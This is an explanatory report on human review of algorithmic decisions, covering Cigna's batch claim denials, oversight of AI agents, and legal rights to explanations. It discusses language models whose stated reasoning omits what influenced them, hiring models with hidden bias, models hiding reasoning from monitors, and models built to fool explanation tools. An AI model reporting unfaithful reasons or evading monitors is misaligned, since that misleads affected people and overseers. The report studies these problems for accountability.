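So people sometimes catch errors, but a legislature can't tell in advance whether a particular group of reviewers will. This supports Green's demand for evidence that oversight works more than his claim that people are unable to do it. His remedy also requires public approval of the software, which suits public agencies better than private lenders. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed a version that could apply to both. Authorities would require tests of human oversight, and if the tests showed that it failed to prevent harm, nobody should rely on it. The final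 text of Article 14 does not prescribe such a test.

### Four ways to improve review

Legislators most often choose training as the remedy, but its record is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training people about automation bias specifically reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Practice with a flawed system may not help either. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

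The AI Act requires two people to separately verify a biometric identification. In the same experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem or follow a wrong instruction. Those crews worked together, however, and separate verification may work better.

Employers can also make reviewers look at the evidence and reach a view before they see the machine's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in an experiment with 199 participants. The people who were slowed down relied less on wrong advice than those who just saw the advice with an explanation, but they did still rely on it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. Employers who adopt such a design also have to pay for the extra time it takes.

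Planting errors in the queue makes them less rare, which matters because people miss rare targets far more often than common ones. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports several cures that failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare again. People improved because they became readier to report a target, which also brings more false alarms. These experiments used images, so the results may not carry over to errors such as a wrongly refused loan, which, unlike a gun, has no recognisable outline. An employer would also have to remove each planted case before anyone received a rejection because of it.

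Counting overrides takes less work, because the software can log them. A reviewer who never disagrees with a system known to be wrong in 5% of cases is almost certainly not reviewing. A high count is harder to interpret. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test and found that managers who overruled its recommendations more often ended up with employees who left sooner. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an auditor would have seen frequent disagreement with the generic AI and might have concluded that oversight was working, even though women were being disadvantaged. The auditor would also have needed to compare outcomes for men and women, as the experts and policymakers whom Gaudeul and colleagues consulted recommended.

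### Review at 1.2 seconds a claim

All four remedies assume that the employer wants reviewers to find errors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a review process at the American health insurer Cigna that seemed to have a different purpose. Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Its PXDX system flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

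Internal Cigna documents showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. One medical director denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many claims they had cleared, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it medically necessary.

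Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It also rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them.

Automation bias explains little in a case like this. The doctors saw nothing that could contradict the software, so training them about the bias would have made no difference. Cigna already had a legal duty to have doctors decide, since many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. A former executive told ProPublica that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

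The first significant ruling came two years later, when the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a proposed class action proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under Cigna's plans, a medical director was to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so using PXDX. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only competent licensed professionals to deny requests on grounds of medical necessity. Drozd found that the complaint alleged a violation of this rule too, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

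This is the clearest statement so far from an American court that a person's click doesn't make a decision human, but it came at a stage when the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Three plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PXDX because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their bills, and they had nothing to rebut it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle in such lawsuits. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment.

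The case is still far from a verdict. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action finish in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Legislators have meanwhile passed laws specifically about AI, which differ in what they require of the reviewer. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), California's law, in force since January 2025, allows only a competent licensed professional to make the final determination of medical necessity. This is close to the rule California already had. Alabama's 2026 law, listed in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*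 (2026), forbids insurers to let AI alone make coverage decisions. An insurer could try to satisfy that wording by having a reviewer sign decisions in batches, though the law also calls for decisions to reflect the patient's own circumstances.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which applies from January 2027, requires a competent clinician or other regulated professional to review and approve a denial based on medical necessity. It also requires audit logs and makes insurers describe their oversight process to the state, but it does not define "review".

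Washington and Indiana specify what the reviewer must do. In Washington, reviewers must evaluate each patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Indiana's law covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. Mondaq reports that an insurer can't use software as the sole basis for downcoding unless a person has first reviewed the patient's medical record. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors would have failed both requirements, and an investigator could show this from a log of which files they opened. The log wouldn't show whether a doctor read a file after opening it, but it would reveal when doctors signed batches of claims without opening the files.

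Indiana's law also applies to "any automated process, system, or tool", which could matter for systems like PXDX. Cigna (2025), in its answer to the lawsuit, denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". A fixed list that matches procedures to diagnoses might well fall outside a law that covers only artificial intelligence, even if the doctors do very little.

Maryland instead monitors how often insurers deny claims. Under a law that took effect in June, insurers report their denials to the state insurance commissioner every quarter, and the commissioner can investigate a significant increase, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. These reports would show a sudden jump in denials, such as one that a new entry on Cigna's list could cause, even if a doctor had signed every denial. Cigna estimated in 2014 that adding a single nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800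 claims a year that it would previously have paid.

### Agents that act before anyone can read

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by calling on other software, and it may finish before a person has read the first step. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a financial adviser agent that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds. If such an agent assesses people's creditworthiness, it is high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 applies to it.

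The Act doesn't define agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that the Act's rules depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider fixes in advance, whereas an agent works out its own steps as it runs. This makes oversight harder on any account of what oversight needs. *The European commitment to human-centered technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues) bases oversight on how well a person can perceive, understand and predict the way a system processes information, and nobody can predict steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet. But *Mind the Gap* also points out that the developer decides which tools and data an agent can reach, so an overseer who can't predict the agent's steps can still know, for example, that it has no access to the payment system.

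Paul and Nandy sort an agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Before an irreversible action, the agent stops and waits for approval. The agent can take a reversible action of moderate risk immediately, and a person reviews it within a set time. For the rest, the agent works alone and people check a random sample.

This arrangement fits Article 14 reasonably well, which requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and autonomy. But a stop button is little help once a payment has left the account. For irreversible actions, the safest reading is that the agent must wait for a human's approval, which puts a human back in the loop as engineers use the term.

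One advantage of sampling is that the chance of finding a mistake can be calculated. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share *p* of its actions and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and the reviewer recognises every mistake, they must check 299 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who recognises only half of the mistakes, which would be better than the experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, must check 598.

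Reviewers' time also limits approval. If an agent sends 200 actions a day for approval and each takes five minutes to check properly, the checks take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time staff can do. With only one reviewer, either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. Paul and Nandy therefore include a test that compares the reviewers' capacity with the length of the queue. An authority could use the same comparison as evidence that a deployer had not given its overseers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

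## What counts as an explanation in law, and does it show how the model decided?

When a lender refuses a loan, the borrower and the employee who reviews the refusal both want to know why. If software recommended the refusal, the quality of the answer depends partly on the type of model. A short decision tree or a sum of weighted factors is interpretable, meaning someone with a little training can follow the calculation from the applicant's data to the result. Nobody can do that with a neural network of many millions of parameters. Researchers instead construct an explanation of its output afterwards, usually with a second program that estimates how much each input mattered.

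Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, not just something that sounds plausible. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, point out that an explanation taken directly from an interpretable model is faithful by design, whereas a post-hoc explanation, which is fitted after the decision, may distort what caused it.

A system can be explainable without being faithful. Gyevnar and colleagues call a system "explainable" if its output comes with an automatically generated statement in the form of an explanation. A weighted sum isn't explainable until somebody adds such a statement, because the weights alone mean little to most applicants. A neural network with a fluent but mistaken explanation would count as explainable. They list relevance and accuracy separately, as things an explainable system should also provide.

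In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposed relying on post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model in every case would be the model itself. Gyevnar and colleagues share the common view that interpretable models are usually somewhat less accurate, but Rudin disputes this for well-organised data such as credit files. When the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in 2018 to explain black-box models, her team at Duke University entered an interpretable model and found it about as accurate as the black boxes.

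### How Shapley values divide up a score

One of the most widely used post-hoc methods comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could have joined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this method to machine learning, treating the features (income, for example) as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

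Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in the set *S* have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do across the population. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output when *i* joins them. All the shares together add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average one.

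The formula becomes much simpler for a weighted sum with independent features. When feature *i* joins, its actual value replaces its average in the sum, and nothing else changes. The output moves by the same amount whichever features came before, so there is nothing left to average:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

Each feature's share is its weight times its distance from the average.

Other models need far more calculation. Thirty features make over a billion possible sets, so the software samples the sets or uses a shortcut. The features in a credit file are also rarely independent. For example, people with high incomes tend to have high card limits. If the software treats the features as independent, it tests the model on combinations that no real applicant has. If it instead chooses values that fit together, a feature that the model doesn't use may receive a share because it is correlated with one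 that the model does use. Both methods produce Shapley values, but the values can differ for the same applicant.

### What NIST means by explainable

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out NIST's approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NISTIR 8312.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes |
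| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under its intended conditions and with sufficient confidence in its output |

Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers call faithfulness. NIST separates it from decision accuracy because a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision. Explanation accuracy can also conflict with the requirement that explanations be meaningful, since a complete account of a complicated model would overwhelm most applicants.

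NIST's AI Risk Management Framework instead distinguishes transparency (what happened in the system), explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user). A well-documented neural network might therefore count as interpretable under the framework, while Rudin would still call it a black box. Both NIST documents are voluntary, so confusing these terms carries no penalty in itself.

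### What European law requires

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals are part of the preamble and don't create duties by themselves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in a 2017 article that the binding text required only general information about how a system works. Gyevnar and colleagues trace the opposite view to Goodman and Flaxman, who derived the right from Article 15, neighbouring articles and the right to contest a decision.

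The EU's highest court settled much of the question of what counts as an explanation on 27 February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an applicant, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. When CK asked the credit company how it had reached its assessment, the company cited trade secrecy. The Court held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the person has to be able to understand the information. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

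Because of the words "actually applied", the ruling comes close to requiring explanations to be faithful. A plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough, and neither would a list of factors that played no part. The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Breaches of the right to an explanation carry the GDPR's higher level of fines, and since SCHUFA these fines can apply to companies that only supply a score.

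The AI Act has separate rules for the organisation that uses a system, called the deployer, and the person the system affects. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output. To comply, a lender needs to know what a score of 463 means and when not to rely on it, which is closer to what NIST means by interpretability. It doesn't need a model that is interpretable in Rudin's sense.

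Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, object that the Act uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably. Article 13 does mix the three ideas, requiring a system to be "transparent" so that someone can "interpret" its output, which the system may help to "explain". Teodorescu and colleagues propose separate definitions and want the law to require measurable standards. Gyevnar and colleagues think it is a mistake to read legal transparency requirements as engineering instructions, because lawmakers want transparency for several purposes and software can serve only some of them.

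Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The list includes software that assesses creditworthiness. Unlike Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human played a real part in making. But a bank could tell an applicant that a loan officer refused the loan because of a low score, not say why the score was low, and still argue that it had explained the main elements of its decision.

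The high-risk rules for these systems apply only from December 2027, so a court won't rule on that argument for some time. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets a maximum fine of €15 million for breaches of Article 13, which protects the deployer, but leaves the penalty for breaches of Article 86 to national law.

### Principal reasons in American law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to send an adverse-action notice with their reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires specific reasons, including the principal ones. Citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the required score isn't enough. An applicant who doesn't receive proper reasons can sue for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

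The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. The reasons must be faithful about which factors the lender used, but they needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

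Colorado's Attorney General applied the same idea to decisions well beyond credit. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, a statement that accompanied the August 2026 draft, lists the principal reasons for an adverse outcome among the things a company must disclose. The draft itself includes examples of wording.

| Wording in the disclosure | Specific enough under the August draft? |
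|---|---|
| The company's internal standards or policies | No |
| The applicant's credit score and length of employment | Yes |
| The applicant's health condition information | Yes |

The last example is very vague. An applicant who learns that "health condition information" was the reason can't tell which condition mattered, or whether the record of it is correct. A credit score is itself the output of a model, so an applicant given a low score as the reason still has to find out elsewhere why it is low.

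Other parts of the August draft were stricter. A company that relied on an inference had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and a company that relied on a risk score had to disclose the number. In one example, a tenant whose landlord doubled the deposit was entitled to learn that the score for likely property damage was 82 out of 100 and that it came from rental history and a credit score. If a single fact, such as a credit score of 580, led to automatic refusal, the company had to disclose that fact too.

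The draft also required companies to describe the principal reasons accurately, and a company that couldn't do so didn't comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers can't use a vendor's tool for decisions in Colorado if the vendor can't supply the principal reasons behind an individual output. A company could withhold trade secrets, but it had to notify the person that it was withholding something.

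Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, commented on the interim draft that followed in October. Her summary, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, points out that an applicant who knows only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer discloses that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or its conclusion.

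Business groups wanted less disclosure. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a rule that entitled people to see their scores on request. He argued that a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer the model, and proposed that companies disclose only the categories of data used to produce the score. He also objected to making companies name every source of the data, which he said those with many vendors could not do.

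Colorado's rules would add little to the reasons that federal law already requires lenders to give for most credit refusals. Under the August draft, a lender that sent a proper federal notice didn't have to write a second set of reasons, but still had to provide information about the software and the applicant's rights. The state's rules matter more where no federal notice is due. The draft gave the example of a bank that sends a debt to collectors because software inferred that the customer was unlikely to pay. The rules adopted in November expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

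California requires an explanation that is closer to the mechanism. Zweifel-Keegan describes the state's access right as letting a person learn how the technology processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output.

### One refusal and two lawful notices

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 550 points, and calculates the score like this:

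score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands of dollars − 1.5 × percentage of card limit in use + 0.5 × months in current job − 30 × missed payments in the past two years

An applicant earns $48,000, is using 70% of their card limit, has been in their job for four months and has missed one payment. Their score is 500 + 96 − 105 + 2 − 30 = 463, so the lender rejects the application.

The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. If the factors are independent, the first comparison gives the Shapley values. The second uses the same formula with different averages.

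| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($ thousands) | +2 | 48 | 55 | −14 | 54 | −12 |
| Card limit in use (%) | −1.5 | 70 | 30 | −60 | 42 | −42 |
| Months in job | +0.5 | 4 | 60 | −28 | 20 | −8 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 1 | 0.5 | −15 | 0.1 | −27 |
| Total | | | | −117 | | −89 |

The average applicant scores 580, and 580 − 117 is 463. Those who just passed average 552, and 552 − 89 is also 463. Both calculations are correct and exact.

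If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants and gives two reasons, the notice will say, "The principal reasons for our decision are the proportion of your card limit in use and your length of employment." If the lender instead compares the applicant with those who barely passed, the missed payment will replace length of employment as the second reason. Either notice would probably satisfy Regulation B.

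The applicant would act differently on each notice. Cutting card use to 30% adds 60 points, which still leaves the score 27 points short. Someone with the first notice might conclude that they also need to stay in their job, but that adds only half a point a month, so making up the difference that way would take another 54 months. Someone with the second notice would learn that the missed payment matters. It stops counting once it is over two years old, and with card use at 30% the score is then at least 551, even if the applicant has just changed jobs. Someone with the first notice would pass at that point too, but wouldn't know that it was time to apply again.

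Neither notice includes the score, the pass mark or the size of any contribution, so the applicant can't tell that card use mattered more than twice as much as time in the job. The notices also don't disclose the comparison group, and nobody could work out why the lender chose those reasons without it. The first notice leaves out two factors that together took 29 points off the applicant's score.

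Other rules would call for different information about the same refusal.

| Rule | Explanation that might be enough | What the applicant still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Card use and length of employment | The score, the pass mark, the other factors and how much each one counted |
| Colorado's August draft, if no federal notice is due | The same reasons, the score of 463 and the data behind it | How much each factor counted |
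| GDPR after Dun & Bradstreet | With card use at 30% and no missed payment, the lender would have approved the loan | The exact weights |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Software scored the application, and a loan officer refused it because of the low score | Possibly why the score was low |

The Chamber's worry about reverse engineering has some basis. The model in this example has only four weights and a constant, so five applicants with suitably different files could work out all five numbers by comparing their scores. The same scores would reveal far less about a neural network. A rule that required scores to be public would therefore most expose the lenders whose models are easiest to explain, though Colorado's draft gave each person only their own score.

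### When explanation methods disagree

If a lender's model is a weighted sum, the lender can calculate exactly how much each factor contributed to the score. With a more complicated model, the lender has to rely on a tool to estimate this, and researchers have found several ways such tools can mislead.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. They replaced the model's trained parameters with random ones, which erased what it had learned. Some tools still produced nearly the same highlights, so those highlights can't have reflected the model's training.

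A company can also deliberately build a model that makes explanation tools give misleading results. LIME, another common post-hoc method, works like Lundberg and Lee's SHAP by feeding a model altered versions of a person's data and measuring how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected the altered data. These models discriminated by race on real data but not on altered data, so the tools often attributed their decisions to harmless features. Teodorescu and colleagues call it "fairwashing" when explanations make a biased model appear unbiased, which can also happen unintentionally.

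Explanation tools can also disagree when no one is trying to mislead. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six of them in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included credit and criminal justice records. The tools often ranked the most important features differently for the same prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements at work. They had no principled way to resolve them, and some just chose their favourite tool.

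This lets a company that has to justify a refusal choose among explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations suit a developer looking for faults but not a dispute, because the company controls the model, the tool and its settings, and can select the explanation that is hardest to challenge. The two notices above came from a much simpler choice, which the commentary on Regulation B expressly allows.

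The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, not the circular.

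Explanation tools can be validated to some extent. The research organisation FinRegLab, working with academics at Stanford, tested them on consumer lending models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some of the tools identified features that affected the models' decisions, though no tool was best at everything. A lender can therefore have some confidence in the reasons it gives only if it has tested its tool on its own model.

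### Whether a model's reasoning reveals its reasons

Language models seem to offer an easier solution because they can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. An employer could copy those sentences into a rejection letter. Researchers have tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a more detailed explanation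 isn't necessarily more faithful.

Reasoning models still did better than older types. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 mentioned one kind of hint 59% of the time, versus 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the figures for current ones may be higher.

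In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models a hiring task with realistic details about the employer and CVs that differed only in names and other signs of race and gender. The models' interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, usually in favour of Black and female candidates. The written reasoning discussed qualifications and gave no sign that race or gender had played a part. An applicant who received that reasoning as an explanation would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

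Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of how it reached an answer with its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, but it isn't the one the model used.

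The evidence is more favourable for tasks that a model can't do without writing down its steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks from a monitor that read their reasoning. This finding helps less with hiring and credit decisions, which are more like the tests with hints because a name or a postcode can change a judgement without any written calculation.

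Under Colorado's August draft, an employer that copied a model's reasoning into its disclosure would have been responsible for the accuracy of what it copied. False reasons fit some definitions of hallucination, but the employer would have been in breach whether or not they were called hallucinations.

### Reasons that a person can contest

Some legal scholars think this evidence doesn't address the purpose of an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Emre Bayamlıoğlu's argument that the right to contest a decision should guide the discussion, so that an explanation is good if it helps someone mount an effective challenge. An applicant can't do much with the workings of a neural network, but they can challenge a reason, for example by showing that it rests on a mistake or doesn't justify refusing a loan.

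The law treats human decision-makers in much the same way. Nobody inspects a loan officer's brain, even though people can be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none mentioned its position. NISTIR 8312 assesses people against its four principles and also finds their explanations unreliable. It would be odd to demand more of software if the applicant can challenge the result either way.

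This defence works when the stated reason would justify the decision by itself. In one example from Colorado's August draft, an organisation refuses a grant for home-buying costs because the applicant's income exceeds a limit of $75,000. If the income is above the limit, the refusal is correct however the software arrived at it. If the applicant proves an income of $71,000, the reason no longer holds and the organisation has to reconsider.

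A credit score is different because there is no separate rule behind it. The lender's policy doesn't require anyone to have been in a job for a year, so four months counts against the applicant only because the model gave it weight. If the notice lists length of employment when the model relied on a postcode, the applicant may send in payslips that prove a longer job history, and the lender may correct the file, rerun the software and get the same refusal. Nobody will have checked the postcode, which might be wrong or a proxy for race.

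Thornhill's comment draws a related distinction between the factors that generated an output and the institution's reasons for acting on it. A lender could have good reasons for following a score that has proved reliable, but those reasons don't help an applicant find out whether their own score was wrong. In Colorado, according to Zweifel-Keegan, people can correct inaccurate data but not scores or predictions. An applicant therefore has to know which piece of data affected the score, and an unfaithful explanation leads them to check the wrong one.

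A fresh review by a person would reduce some of this harm. If the reviewer reads the whole file and reaches their own view, the applicant can argue that they deserve the loan without knowing how the software rejected them. This is the strongest argument for putting contestability before faithfulness. But it depends on the reviewer not just deferring to the software's output, and experiments on human oversight give little reason to assume this. Federal credit law requires the lender to give reasons but doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision.

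Unfaithful reasons do the most harm when the real reason is unlawful. An applicant whom Slack's models rejected because of race would have received a list of harmless features and found nothing to contest. Edwards and Veale warn of an "illusion of a legal right", in which a company may make poor automated decisions as long as it attaches some explanation to them. They prefer measures such as impact assessments, which examine the system before it affects anyone. An explanation of a single decision can't reveal a pattern of discrimination, because that requires a comparison between groups.

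An authority with access to the model can roughly test whether the stated reasons are faithful. It can change the factor given in the notice and rerun the application with everything else unchanged. In the example above, raising the time in the job from 4 months to 60 should add 28 points. If it adds nothing, length of employment was not a reason. The authority can also change a factor that the notice doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the score changes. Testing a sample of refusals this way would take little time, but neither Regulation B nor Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act require it.

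An individual applicant usually can't run these tests, because the lender controls the model. In an American lawsuit, the applicant would first need enough evidence to reach the stage where they can demand the lender's records. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes it easier to check an explanation in Europe, since a company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to an authority or court. The authority or court could then compare the explanation with the calculation, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

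## How did "high risk" come to mean a list of uses?

The AI Act's duties on human oversight, instructions and explanations apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider first has to work out whether its system is one. An engineer would expect to do this by estimating the probability and severity of harm, which together make up risk in safety engineering. Both depend on the particular machine and how people use it. For example, an industrial press with a faulty guard poses more risk in a factory that runs it day and night than in a workshop that runs it one day a week.

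The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If a machine can fail in several ways, the engineer multiplies the probability *p* of each failure by the severity *s* of the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

The total is the expected harm. When there are no reliable figures, engineers often use a risk matrix, a grid that grades probability from "rare" to "frequent" and severity from "minor" to "fatal", and marks which combinations are acceptable.

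Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as engineers do, as the probability of "an occurrence of harm" combined with "the severity of that harm". This is almost word for word the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write international safety standards. But Article 6 classifies AI as high-risk if it is in certain products that EU safety law already regulates or is for a use listed in Annex III, without requiring anyone to combine a probability with a severity.

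### From the White Paper to Annex III

In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission first proposed to treat a system as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and if the way people used it was also likely to create such risks. Its 2021 draft law listed high-risk uses instead, which left less room for judgement about individual cases.

According to Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed in December 2022 to let providers assess for themselves whether a listed system was truly high-risk. Parliament wanted stricter rules in other respects but kept this exemption in its own 2023 version. Smuha and Yeung think the exemption diluted protection that was already limited. They also object that the law treats AI as a stand-alone product, like a toy or a radio,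 when in practice it is often part of a much larger social system.

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes software that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but not software that prices car insurance. Antje von Ungern-Sternberg explains the choice of areas in her introduction to the conference volume *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025). In some areas, she writes, people face a powerful body such as an employer or the police. In others, they depend on something, such as schools or courts, to exercise their rights.

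Legislators assessed risk once, for whole categories of use. Outsiders cannot check how they reached those assessments. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's 2025 guidelines contained a specific method for calculating risk.

### What a provider has to check

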